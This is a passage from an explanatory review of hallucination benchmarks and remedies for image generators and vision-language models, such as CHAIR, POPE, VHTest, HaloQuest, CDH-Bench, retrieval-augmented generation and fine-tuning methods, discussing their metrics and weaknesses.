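The automatic scores are only moderately reliable. Their rank correlation with human scores was 0.615 for unnamed subjects, almost the same as VQAScore's 0.613, and 0.58 for science, compared with VQAScore's 0.49.

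### How the generators of 2026 compare

*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten newer generators on prompts that depend on facts from science, mathematics and society. For example, a picture of a convex lens must show parallel rays of light meeting after they pass through the lens. As in I-HallA's strict score, a picture passes only if it passes every required question. Google's Nano Banana 2 came first and ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Lite second, while Midjourney V7 came last despite its strength in aesthetics. The generators usually drew the right objects but had more trouble with relations, labels, formulas and arrows.

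The strict rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview agreed with people on 94.5% of individual questions but on only 88.1% of whole images. In a repeat run with the same settings, the figures fell to 91.7% and 83.5%. The ranking is more dependable than the exact scores, since the top two generators stayed the same in that run and with two other judges, and no generator moved more than two places.

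Here too, writing the facts into the prompts helped, raising the share of pictures that passed from 27.1% to 40.8%, though most still failed. Yu and colleagues caution that the longer prompts also contain more instructions to follow, so the change does not measure only the effect of missing knowledge.

KnowVis includes none of OpenAI's generators. In *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), a benchmark of natural-science illustrations, GPT Image 2 had the highest average for faithfulness to instructions (0.664), ahead of Nano Banana Pro (0.629). Qwen-Image-2.0 Pro had the highest average for semantic precision (0.747).

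Lim, Ham and colleagues reused I-HallA's prompts with new questions based on reference pictures and a language model's knowledge. On a scale of 0 to 100, Nano Banana Pro scored 90.8 in science and 87.8 in history, while the open generator FLUX.2-dev scored 63.2 and 76.9. These scores are not comparable with DALL-E 3's 0.661 and 0.666 because the questions and judge are different.

### Looking up the facts before drawing

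A generator cannot know about a product released after its training. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Factual Image Generation*, introduced a method called ORIG that searches the web for text and pictures before drawing. It works as follows:

1. A multimodal model, such as GPT-5, runs a quick search to learn what the prompt refers to.
2. It lists what it still needs to know and decides whether to search for text or pictures.
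3. It discards results that are irrelevant or conflict with the other evidence.
4. It decides whether the evidence is sufficient and searches again if not.
5. It extracts the visible details, writes a longer prompt and passes it to the image generator with the best reference pictures.

For a prompt about a Tesla Optimus robot shaking hands with a Unitree G1, the text search gives the robots' heights, about 173 and 127 centimetres, and the image search shows what they look like.

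The researchers tested ORIG on their own benchmark, FIG-Eval, which has 514 prompts and 4,093 true-or-false questions, with GPT-5 as the judge. The table compares four conditions: the original prompt, a prompt that GPT-5 expanded from its own knowledge, ORIG with GPT-5, and correct reference material that people collected.

| Generator | Original prompt (%) | Expanded by GPT-5 (%) | ORIG (%) | Correct references (%) |
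|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 19.0 | 31.5 | 39.7 | 74.5 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 32.1 | 40.4 | 50.1 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 34.6 | 41.4 | 51.4 | 81.8 |

ORIG added 17 to 21 percentage points in total, but about half of this gain came from GPT-5's own knowledge. The search itself added 8 to 10 points, the difference between the second and third columns. Even with correct references, the generators failed about a fifth to a quarter of the questions, so finding the facts is only part of the task.

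These gains probably exceed what users would see with ordinary prompts. The researchers began with 1,132 prompts, removed unclear or trivial ones, and discarded any that models could already draw correctly without a search. The right answer to every question is also "True", so a judge that tends to agree would raise all the scores. GPT-5's scores correlated closely with people's, at 0.93, but Tian and colleagues calculated this from averages for whole classes of subject, in which opposite mistakes can cancel out.

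ORIG added much less on I-HallA:

| Generator | Science | With ORIG | History | With ORIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.728 | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.712 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.818 | 0.852 | 0.796 | 0.822 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 0.826 | 0.854 | 0.806 | 0.834 |

Tian and colleagues explain that strong models have already learned most of the textbook facts that I-HallA tests, so searching helps them less. Qwen-Image, the weakest of the three models, gained the most.

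I-HallA's ceiling may also hide some of ORIG's benefit. With ORIG, Gemini's science score almost equals the 0.856 that factual pictures received in the original study. If the two studies' judges are comparable, the benchmark could hardly measure any further improvement in science. But Gemini gained only 0.028 in history, where it had more room to improve, so the ceiling cannot be the whole explanation.

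On FIG-Eval, by contrast, search helped the stronger generators slightly more than it helped Qwen-Image, but rewriting the prompt helped them less. With the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-72B in place of GPT-5, expanding the prompt raised Qwen-Image from 19.0% to 28.1% but Gemini only from 34.6% to 34.9%. Searching then raised Gemini to 41.6%. A strong generator therefore gains little from a prompt that adds information it learned in training, but it can still use information that its training did not include. Averaged over the three generators, ORIG's gain was largest for products, at 24.9 percentage points, and smallest for culture, at 12.5.

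A fixed third round of searches found slightly more of the relevant facts, but Gemini's accuracy fell from 51.4% to 50.9%. Tian and colleagues suggest that extra details and irrelevant objects in the reference pictures distract the generator. To reduce irrelevant objects, the method in *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) checks candidate pictures against written sources and one another, then crops them to the relevant part. According to the survey *Agentic Visual Generation* (2026), World-To-Image first tests whether a failure comes from missing knowledge and retrieves information only if it does.

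Lim, Ham and colleagues instead correct the image after generating it. Their method, FAGER, turns the questions an image fails into instructions for an image editor, or has the generator start again if the main subject is wrong. With the better of two editors, one round raised FLUX.1-dev's score on I-HallA's science prompts from 67.0 to 76.4. The same system chose the corrections and scored the result, so an independent judge might find a smaller improvement.

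## Benchmarks that test answers about images

A test for hallucinated answers needs a record of what each image shows. The oldest tests take that record from COCO, the set of labelled photographs used to train GenEval's object detector. Two of these tests, CHAIR and POPE, still appear regularly in 2026 papers.

### CHAIR

CHAIR measures how often a model's description mentions objects that aren't in the picture. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions:

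CHAIR_i = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = sentences with a hallucinated object / all sentences

One model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" about a picture with no bench. The sentence mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so CHAIR_i is 1/3 and CHAIR_s is 1. Today's models often write several sentences per picture, and researchers usually calculate CHAIR_s as the share of whole descriptions that contain a hallucinated object.

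A program does the counting by matching words to COCO's 80 types of object with a list of synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. It does not count "hot dog" as a dog. It then checks each object against both COCO's labels and the captions that people wrote for the same photograph. With only one source, the program counted too many hallucinations, because COCO labels dining tables but not coffee tables, which people also call tables, and people's captions leave out many objects.

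Rohrbach and colleagues found a hallucinated object in 7.4% to 17.7% of captions from the models of 2018. They also found that making captions more similar to human ones could make hallucination worse. Training the TopDown model directly on CIDEr, a standard measure of this similarity, raised its CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2 but also raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

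CHAIR scores depend heavily on the wording of the request. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) reports that the multimodal model LLaVA hallucinated an object in 32.7% of captions when asked for "a short caption" and in 62.7% when asked for "a brief description" of the same photographs.

### POPE

To avoid this problem, Li and colleagues designed POPE, which replaces descriptions with yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" The standard version has 500 COCO photographs. Each set of questions includes three about objects in the photograph and three about absent ones. There are three ways to choose the absent objects, which makes 9,000 questions in total:

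- **Random.** Any absent object can appear in a question.
- **Popular.** The questions use the absent objects that are most common in the collection as a whole.
- **Adversarial.** The questions use absent objects that often appear together with something in the photograph, such as a chair when the photograph shows a dining table.

The popular and adversarial sets exploit a pattern in the models' captions, where roughly half of the hallucinated objects were among COCO's ten most common. As expected, the random set was the easiest and the adversarial set the hardest. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models tested, answered 88.7% of the random set correctly, 81.4% of the popular set and 74.4% of the adversarial set.

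The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it gets a respectable-looking F1 of 0.67 without using the image. Three of the five models answered "yes" at least 95% of the time, and their F1 scores were between 0.66 and 0.69.

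Li and colleagues reported that LLaVA's F1 on POPE ranged only from 0.667 to 0.687 across four wordings of the question, whereas its CHAIR_i ranged from 10.5% to 18.8%. This stability is weak support for POPE, because a model that nearly always answers "yes" will get an F1 of about 0.67 with any wording. The agreement between answers and captions is better support. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" for 1,445 objects, and only five of them appeared in its captions.

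Scores are now much higher, even for fairly small open models. *SAKED* (2026), which proposes a method for reducing hallucination as a model generates its answer, reports an average F1 of 0.85.

### Why COCO photographs are a limited test

CHAIR and POPE test only whether an object is present. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2026) had people check about 104,000 sentences that newer models wrote about pictures. For many models, the most common mistakes concerned attributes such as colour and texture, which neither CHAIR nor POPE measures. GPT-5 made a mistake in 6.5% of its sentences, and ShareGPT, an older open model, in 26.6%. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent from sentence to sentence, about half of its ten-sentence descriptions would contain at least one.

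Some of COCO's labels are also wrong. If they omit a chair that is in the photograph, POPE may count a correct "yes" to a question about the chair as a hallucination. *RePOPE* (2025) reports new labels for POPE's photographs. The errors were unevenly spread across the parts of POPE, and correcting them noticeably changed the ranking of models. Some later papers, including *Mask What Matters* (2026), use the corrected labels, so their POPE scores are not directly comparable with those based on the original labels.

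COCO photographs can also make a model look better than it is, because the model may have trained on them or may guess correctly from common sense. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4V about the shapes of objects, it answered all 100 questions about COCO photographs correctly but fewer than half of those about new pictures.

### How VHTest makes harder pictures

Those new pictures come from VHTest, which Huang and colleagues built in five steps:

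1. **Find confusing pairs.** A program compares pairs of COCO photographs, x₁ and x₂, using the vectors from CLIP's vision encoder, f_C, and those from DINOv2, f_D. Its measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The program keeps a pair if cos(f_C(x₁), f_C(x₂)) ≥ 0.9 and cos(f_D(x₁), f_D(x₂)) ≤ 0.55. Of these, the researchers took the 200 pairs that CLIP rated most similar.
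2. **Test a model on them.** People wrote 800 questions and answers about these photographs, 100 for each of the eight modes of hallucination. GPT-4V got 204 wrong.
3. **Describe what misleads the model.** GPT-4V received a photograph, the question, its own wrong answer and the detail it had got wrong. It then explained the likely cause and how to make similar pictures. The researchers collected ten such explanations for each mode and had GPT-4V summarise them in one description.
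4. **Draw new pictures.** DALL-E 3 generated pictures from each description.
5. **Write the questions and answers.** People filled in templates such as "Describe the shape of the [object] in the picture" and wrote the correct answers by hand.

The 1,200 questions, 150 for each mode, took about 300 hours of human work. People also have to mark the answers, so Huang and colleagues made a second version with yes-or-no questions that a program can mark. Half of the correct answers are "yes", so guessing scores 0.5 on average.

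These are GPT-4V's scores, which are now mainly of historical interest:

| Mode | COCO photographs | Generated pictures | Generated pictures, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 0.880 | 0.427 | 0.627 |
| Shape | 1.000 | 0.487 | 0.760 |
| Colour | 0.920 | 0.460 | 0.587 |
| Orientation | 0.280 | 0.153 | 0.560 |
| Text reading | 0.600 | 0.367 | 0.573 |
| Size | 0.980 | 0.413 | 0.687 |
| Position | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.580 |
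| Counting | 0.600 | 0.213 | 0.513 |
| Average | 0.745 | 0.383 | 0.611 |

GPT-4V's average of 0.611 on yes-or-no questions is weak, because random guessing would score about 0.5. It could reach 0.611 by answering only about 22% of the questions reliably and guessing at random on the rest. On counting questions, it scored barely above chance.

### What adversarial selection does to a score

Adversarial selection means choosing test items because a model is likely to get them wrong. It reveals weaknesses efficiently, but the score doesn't estimate how often the model makes mistakes in normal use.

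Building a test from questions that one model got wrong can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose two models each answer 80% of ordinary questions correctly and make their mistakes independently. On a test made up only of questions the first model got wrong, the first model will score 0% and the second 80%, although they are equally good.

VHTest uses a milder form of selection. Its descriptions came from GPT-4V's mistakes, but it keeps generated pictures that GPT-4V understood correctly. Even though the benchmark targeted its mistakes, GPT-4V scored higher than the two other models in the main comparison, LLaVA-1.5 (0.229) and MiniGPT-v2 (0.075).

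The results for shape suggest that the generated pictures were harder for reasons besides GPT-4V's particular weaknesses. GPT-4V had made no mistakes about shape in the COCO photographs, so the researchers had to invent wrong answers for it to explain. Its accuracy on shape still fell from 1.000 on the photographs to 0.487 on the generated pictures. The generated pictures may be more complex or unusual than the photographs.

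The photographs came from pairs that CLIP confuses, so even the score of 0.745 is not an estimate of performance on ordinary photographs. The fall from 0.745 to 0.383 is therefore the difference between a difficult selection and a harder one.

### VHExpansion and the same question reversed

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Generating Visual Hallucination Test Cases for Multimodal Large Language Models*, introduced VHExpansion, which makes new test items from existing ones without human work. It changes the picture or the question in three ways:

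- **Ordinary changes to the picture.** A program adds noise or blur, changes the brightness or compresses the file. The correct answer should stay the same.
- **Adversarial changes to the picture.** With access to an open model's weights, a program searches for a change too small for people to notice that moves the picture's vectors as far as possible from the original ones. If the model already answers wrongly, the program instead looks for a change that keeps the vectors similar.
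- **Negation.** A language model reverses the question, for example by changing "Is there a dog?" to "Is there no dog?", and the correct answer changes with it.

Negation leads to a stricter score, symmetric accuracy, which counts an item only if the model answers both the original question and the reversed one correctly. This removes an advantage that a biased guesser can have. Suppose a model guesses "yes" with probability p, and the correct answer is "yes" for a share q of the questions. Then

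accuracy = p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

symmetric accuracy = p·(1 − p)

If 90% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" has an accuracy of 90% and a symmetric accuracy of 0. Random guessing gives a symmetric accuracy of at most 0.25.

On the yes-or-no version of VHTest, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.709 but a symmetric accuracy of 0.423. Its accuracy was well above GPT-4V's 0.611, though this may be partly because VHTest's pictures targeted GPT-4V.

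The stricter score, symmetric accuracy, can change which model looks better. On POPE, Cambrian-1 had slightly higher accuracy than LLaVA-NeXT (0.887 to 0.879) but lower symmetric accuracy (0.745 to 0.798). This is surprising because POPE has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so ordinary accuracy already gives no advantage to a model that always says "yes".

One explanation is that reversed questions also test whether a model can handle negation. In everyday English, "no" is an ambiguous reply to "Is there no dog?" A model could correctly identify what is in the picture and still be marked wrong, so symmetric accuracy does not measure only visual hallucination.

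### Questions with no valid answer

People often ask about things that a picture doesn't show. Wang, Bingham and colleagues, in *HaloQuest*, wrote questions of this kind for both photographs and generated pictures. The generated ones came from online galleries of Midjourney and Stable Diffusion images, and people kept those that were unusual but still easy to understand. The benchmark has 7,748 questions, of which 608 are for evaluation and the rest for training. There are three types:

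- **False premise.** The question assumes something untrue, such as asking whether a man's earring is gold or silver when he wears none.
- **Insufficient context.** The picture doesn't contain the answer, as when someone asks for the name of an unidentifiable city.
- **Visually challenging.** The picture contains the answer, but finding it requires attention to a small detail, a count or a position.

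The table shows accuracy according to human markers. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro only on pictures without people.

| Model | All questions (%) | False premise (%) | Insufficient context (%) | Visually challenging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (13 billion parameters) | 10.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 30.6 |
| BEiT-3 | 35.9 | 24.1 | 9.1 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 68.5 | 80.6 | 58.3 |
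| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.1 | 80.4 | 91.0 | 57.3 |

LLaVA almost never rejected a false premise or answered that it couldn't tell. The two commercial models usually did, but had more trouble with visual details. As with VHTest, these scores overstate how often the models fail in normal use, because reviewers looked at models' answers and removed or rewrote questions that seemed too easy.

HaloQuest also gives some evidence that generated pictures are a fair substitute for photographs. Across models, the correlation between accuracy on the two kinds of picture was 0.97. The published scores still give a correlation of about 0.92 without GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, very strong models that could inflate the figure. However, a model's accuracy can differ between the two kinds, as with BEiT-3, which scored 41.2% on generated pictures and 26.3% on photographs.

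HallusionBench, from 2024, asks related questions about original and edited pictures, including charts, maps and optical illusions. It has 346 images and 1,129 questions, according to *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026). Some questions come with no image (*ESC*, 2026). If a model gives the same answer to a question about a chart before and after someone edits the relevant bar, it is probably relying on patterns learned in training rather than on the chart.

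*TGIF* (2026) lists three scores for HallusionBench: accuracy over all questions, over question pairs and over figures. The pair score is stricter because a model gets credit only if it answers all the questions in a group correctly. GPT-4V's pair score was 31.42% in the original study, and every other model scored below 16%.

### CDH-Bench and pictures that defy common sense

*CDH-Bench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 300 pairs of generated pictures. Each pair has an ordinary picture and another that is as similar as possible except for one strange feature. A third of the pairs involve counts (a hand with six fingers), a third attributes (a blue banana) and a third relations (mice hunting a cat). People checked that the strange feature was clear and central.

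Both pictures in a pair come with the same two questions. One has a yes-or-no answer, such as "Does the chicken have 2 wings and not 6 wings?" The other is multiple choice, with the correct answers for both pictures and two other wrong answers among the options. The model sees one picture at a time. If A_ordinary and A_strange are its accuracies on the two kinds of picture, then

accuracy drop = A_ordinary − A_strange

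relative drop = (A_ordinary − A_strange) / A_ordinary

For multiple-choice questions, Chen and colleagues also calculated what share of the errors on strange pictures gave the common-sense answer. If a model picked among the three wrong options at random, this share would be about a third.

| Model | Yes or no, strange (%) | Yes or no, ordinary (%) | Multiple choice, strange (%) | Multiple choice, ordinary (%) | Errors that match common sense (%) |
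|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 90.3 | 87.7 | 81.7 | 89.0 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview | 83.7 | 91.3 | 71.7 | 94.3 | 72 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 76.7 | 91.7 | 64.7 | 91.7 | 77 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75.9 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 95.6 | 82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75.7 | 93.3 | 64.7 | 94.0 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.0 | 88.3 | 66.0 | 87.3 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.0 | 93.3 | 53.3 | 94.3 | 79 |
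| GPT-5.4 | 63.7 | 93.3 | 58.9 | 94.7 | 73 |

Although these models were recent in March 2026, most still made many more mistakes on the strange pictures. GPT-5.4 did particularly badly on multiple-choice questions about strange counts, answering 48% correctly, compared with 90% for ordinary counts. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 79% on strange counts and 80% on ordinary ones, so a large drop is not inevitable.

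A tendency to favour one answer could distort the yes-or-no results. In the published examples, the question states the common-sense version first, so the right answer is "yes" for the ordinary picture and "no" for the strange one. A model that tends to answer "yes" would therefore seem to favour common sense, even if its answers did not depend on what chickens or hands normally look like. A tendency to answer "no" could partly explain Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's better result on strange pictures.

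A bias towards "yes" can't explain the multiple-choice results, where the average drop was 25.2 percentage points, compared with 16.4 on the yes-or-no questions. Some of the multiple-choice questions even include a hint, as in "What is unusual about the hands in this image?" In all eight models, the wrong answers matched common sense much more often than they would by chance.

Larger models and models that reason before answering did somewhat better. In the Qwen3-VL family, average accuracy on strange pictures rose from 36.2% for the model with 2 billion parameters to 50.8% for the one with 32 billion. The version of the larger model that reasons before answering reached 58.4%.

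A follow-up study, *When Model Priors Conflict with Visual Evidence* (Chen, Hu and Luo, 2026), had two open models score the possible answers with and without the picture. When a model was wrong about a strange picture, it usually chose the answer it had scored highest without the picture, especially on questions about counts and relations.

This suggests a correction that requires no retraining of the model. If s_I(y) is the score of answer y with the picture and s_P(y) is its score without it, the corrected score is

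s_C(y) = s_I(y) − λ·s_P(y)

where λ sets the strength of the correction. A large fixed λ would spoil many correct answers about ordinary pictures, so a small function estimates λ for each case, and the answer changes only if the evidence for the new one is strong. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy on strange pictures rose by 7.8 percentage points for Qwen3-VL-32B and 7.0 for LLaVA-1.6-34B. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by no more than 0.4 points. The method needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it can't yet correct a free description.

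### How a model can score better by saying less

A model that describes an image freely can avoid mistakes by mentioning fewer objects. If each object it mentions has an independent 5% chance of not being in the picture, a description with 3 objects has a 14% chance of containing at least one hallucination, and a description with 12 objects has a 46% chance. CHAIR_s is therefore more than three times as high for the longer descriptions, even though the model is equally reliable per object.

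The type of description requested can greatly affect how often a model hallucinates objects. When Li and colleagues asked InstructBLIP for short captions, 3.7% of them contained a hallucinated object. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) asked it for detailed descriptions, and 50.8% contained one.

CHAIR_i accounts for the number of objects a description mentions, but a model can still lower its score by naming only the most obvious ones. Measuring object recall, the share of objects in the picture that the description mentions, reveals this.

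Gu, Santana and Cruz (2026) point out in *Evidence-Calibrated Selective Decoding for Reliable Visual Question Answering* that a model can have a lower error rate because it declines to answer half of the questions, without being any better at answering. They recommend reporting the share of questions answered alongside the error rate.

HaloQuest has a related weakness, because about 70% of its evaluation questions have a false premise or insufficient context. A model that always replied "the picture doesn't show that" might get most of these right and score about as well as GPT-4o. HaloQuest scores visually challenging questions separately, and the model would do badly on those.

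Fazli and colleagues investigated whether published remedies for hallucination work partly by making models output less. They tested six decoding-time methods, which alter how a model selects words without changing its weights. VCD and M3ID compare the word probabilities for the real picture with those for an altered input. AGLA and CAAC adjust the model's attention to parts of the picture, while CEI and AFTER change its internal activations.

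The researchers applied each method to three older 7-billion-parameter models and had them describe 500 COCO photographs. Each cell below shows the percentage of descriptions with a hallucinated object, followed by object recall, also as a percentage.

| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 / 64.7 | 46.6 / 79.6 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| VCD | 42.6 / 69.9 | 53.8 / 80.0 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
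| M3ID | 40.8 / 65.2 | 56.2 / 82.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |
| AGLA | 29.6 / 59.4 | 55.2 / 78.2 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
| CAAC | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.2 / 74.4 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 30.6 / 64.5 | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AFTER | 25.8 / 62.9 | 39.6 / 76.5 | 30.6 / 69.4 |

Fazli and colleagues report a correlation of 0.73 between the hallucination rate and object recall, which matches the seven results for LLaVA-NeXT. With so few points, the approximate 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below 0 to 0.96, so this correlation is weak evidence by itself. But the pattern also holds for the other two models, with correlations of about 0.90 and 0.79.

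VCD and M3ID are meant to reduce hallucination, but they increased it in every case here. The researchers used default settings rather than tuning each method for each model, which may have disadvantaged some methods.

Saying less accounts for only part of the improvement in the methods that worked. With CEI, InstructBLIP's hallucination rate fell by two fifths, while its recall fell by less than a tenth. The share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated fell from 15.9% to 8.0%, so the method removed a much larger proportion of false objects than of true ones. Someone who needs accurate descriptions might gladly accept the lower recall. AFTER lengthened LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions from 173 to 216 tokens, although they mentioned slightly fewer of the objects in the picture.

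Fazli and colleagues tested whether the methods improved vision and reasoning more generally, using MMSTAR, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that a model shouldn't be able to answer without the picture. They found no reliable gain. No method raised the average score on more than one of the three models, and the largest increase was 1.8 percentage points. Gains in one subject often came with losses in another. For example, AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's score in mathematics by 6.4 points but lowered its score in science and technology by 10.4.

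MMSTAR may be so hard for these models that small improvements don't show in their scores. Without any remedy, they scored between 32.0% and 33.6%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. Each subject has only 250 questions, so many of the changes within a subject could be due to chance.

The study didn't test larger or newer models, or remedies that change a model's weights, such as fine-tuning on corrected answers. Such remedies could teach a model to recognise more of what a picture shows, which would both raise recall and lower hallucination, but they could also teach it to be cautious.

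## Better fine-tuning data for image generators

Fine-tuning on suitable examples can make an image generator follow prompts more closely. In most of this research, another model helps produce these examples by writing captions, choosing pictures or rewriting prompts, so the generator can learn that model's tendencies along with its corrections.

### Rewriting the captions

Early generators learned from whatever text web pages attached to their images. That text often leaves out the background and the number and positions of objects, and some of it has little to do with the picture. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) describes how OpenAI addressed this for DALL-E 3 in 2023 by training a captioning model to write long descriptions and using it to recaption the training images.

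To isolate the effect of rewriting captions, OpenAI trained three smaller generators that differed only in their captions. One used the original captions, one used 95% short rewritten captions, and one used 95% long rewritten captions. Both generators trained on rewritten captions had slightly higher CLIPScores than the first on prompts taken from the original captions, and much higher scores on long, descriptive prompts. DALL-E 3's lead over DALL-E 2 is weaker evidence that rewriting captions helps, because OpenAI made other improvements at the same time.

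DALL-E 3 was trained on 95% rewritten captions and 5% original ones. The original captions were included to limit the captioning model's influence. Betker and colleagues warned that patterns in the rewritten captions, such as always starting with "a", could be hard to notice and would become biases of the generator. The captioning model's mistakes carried over too. It was unreliable about where objects were and invented species names for plants and birds, and DALL-E 3 was unreliable at drawing both positions and particular species.

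Generators trained on long captions work best with long prompts, so Betker and colleagues had GPT-4 expand short ones. "A bird scaring a scarecrow" became a scene in a sunlit field, with a scarecrow in tattered clothes and a straw hat. With expanded prompts, the share of DrawBench pictures judged correct rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. The researchers told GPT-4V, which judged the pictures, to ignore objects that the original prompt didn't mention, so the added scenery could not lower the score.

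*A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) reports that fine-tuning an existing generator on rewritten captions also brings broad improvements. *Precision or Recall?* (2024) finds that accuracy and completeness in captions both help a generator follow prompts, but accuracy helps more. More recently, Zeng and colleagues found that long captions still produce stronger generators and that the choice of captioning model matters. They also found that these generators do worse on short prompts unless a language model expands the prompts first.

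### Keeping only pictures that pass a check

A generator that sometimes follows a prompt correctly can learn from its own successes. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *DreamSync*, used question answering to find them:

1. A language model, PaLM 2, writes 28,250 prompts and about ten questions for each.
2. The generator draws eight pictures per prompt.
3. A multimodal model, BLIP-2, answers the questions, and a second model rates how attractive each picture is.
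4. A program discards pictures that score below 0.9 for correct answers or 0.6 for appearance. If several pictures for one prompt remain, it keeps the most attractive.
5. The generator trains on the remaining pictures with LoRA, and the process starts again.

After three rounds, SDXL's average TIFA score rose from 83.5 to 85.2, and the share of pictures with every answer right rose from 45.5% to 49.2%. BLIP-2 both chose the training pictures and scored these results, but the gain was about the same with a different judge. When people answered questions about the pictures, the share of correct answers rose from 70.9% to 74.3%.

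These gains are real but small, partly because the generator has to produce a good picture before it can learn from one. Eight attempts have a 57% chance of including a success if the generator succeeds one time in ten, but only an 8% chance if it succeeds one time in a hundred. When prompted with "the eye of the planet Jupiter", SDXL drew a human eye. Three rounds of training made the eye look more like Jupiter, but the picture was still wrong.

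The filter also lets some errors through. With ten questions and a threshold of 0.9, a picture of three monkeys can fail the question about number and still become a training example for "four brown monkeys". Because the questions come from the prompt, they can't detect details that the prompt didn't request, such as a sunset, and choosing the most attractive picture might even favour such additions.

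### Errors that persist from coarse to fine

Two studies from November 2026 look more closely at what a generator learns from corrective examples. Qiao and colleagues studied Infinity, a visual autoregressive model that draws a picture scale by scale. Their main example is a man who should be carrying a folded chair behind a bicycle. The model had set his wrong pose by the fifth scale, a grid of just 12 by 12 tokens, and the later scales only sharpened it.

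The scale at which an error became fixed varied between pictures, so Qiao and colleagues decided against training only the coarse scales. They do not report how often errors persisted or were corrected at a later scale. The pattern is plausible given how the model works, but the published evidence for it is mostly this example.

Their remedy is to fine-tune Infinity with LoRA and give more weight to the tokens it is unsure about. Infinity represents each token as a string of D bits. During training, the model receives the prompt and the correct earlier tokens, then predicts each bit of the next one. Its confidence in token t is the average probability it gives to the correct bits:

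c_t = (1/D) · Σ_j P(correct value of bit j)

A formula turns this confidence into a weight between 0 and 1:

m_t = clip((0.7 − c_t) / (0.7 − 0.3), 0, 1)

Here "clip" replaces negative results with 0 and results above 1 with 1. A token with a confidence of 0.7 or more has no influence on training, and a token at 0.3 or less has full influence. Since a bit has only two possible values, pure guessing gives a confidence of 0.5 and a weight of 0.5, so a token gets full weight only when the model favours the wrong bits.

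If ℓ_t is the ordinary prediction error for token t, the loss for scale s is the weighted average

L_s = Σ m_t·ℓ_t / (Σ m_t + ε)

where both sums run over the tokens in that scale and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a scale had only three tokens, with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Their weights would be 0, 0.25 and 0.75, so the last token would account for three quarters of the average. Averaging within each scale also stops the fine scales, which have far more tokens, from dominating. The full loss is

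L = Σ_s ω_s·L_s + 0.01·L_reg

where ω_s is the weight of each scale. L_reg penalises the model for departing from its original predictions on prompts that it already drew correctly.

Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that low confidence is only a rough guide to where hallucinations occur. A model may also have low confidence in details unrelated to the prompt, such as the texture of a wall. The earlier tokens are also always correct in training, so the model gets practice at avoiding errors but little at recovering from its own.

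### How much of the gain came from the weighting

To measure the effect of the weighting, Qiao and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on the same data with equal weights. These are the overall scores on InfiHall-Bench:

| Model | Before | Equal weights | Confidence weights | Gain from fine-tuning on the data | Further gain from weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinity-2B | 50.83 | 57.30 | 58.13 | 6.47 | 0.83 |
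| Infinity-8B-512 | 56.42 | 63.80 | 64.77 | 7.38 | 0.97 |
| Infinity-8B | 65.77 | 66.35 | 67.49 | 0.58 | 1.14 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the new data produced nearly 90% of the improvement in the two weaker models. The weighting contributed more only for Infinity-8B, where the total gain was small.

Infinity-8B also got worse on some measures. Its score for requested parts fell from 76.55 to 70.12 with equal weights and to 72.04 with confidence weights. Equal weighting lowered four of its five skill scores and raised only the one for spatial relations. The overall score could still rise because the judge assigns it separately.

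Qiao and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it is unclear whether differences of about one point would hold with a different random seed. The weighting helped all three models, but if it had no effect, there would still be a one in eight chance of seeing all three improve.

A larger gap is that, although a language model wrote the training prompts, the paper does not report where the matching images came from or how many there were. If a stronger generator produced them, the weaker Infinity models may have improved by imitating it. That would also help explain why Infinity-8B gained so little.

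The training prompts also closely resemble the test prompts. A language model wrote both sets from similar instructions, which asked for the same five skills, and Qiao and colleagues did not test the fine-tuned models on any other benchmark. The improvement may therefore come partly from training on this kind of prompt. Infinity-8B's final lead of 0.41 points over FLUX.1-dev is weak evidence that it is the better model, since FLUX.1-dev was not fine-tuned on such prompts.

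### Why a corrected prompt can teach scenery

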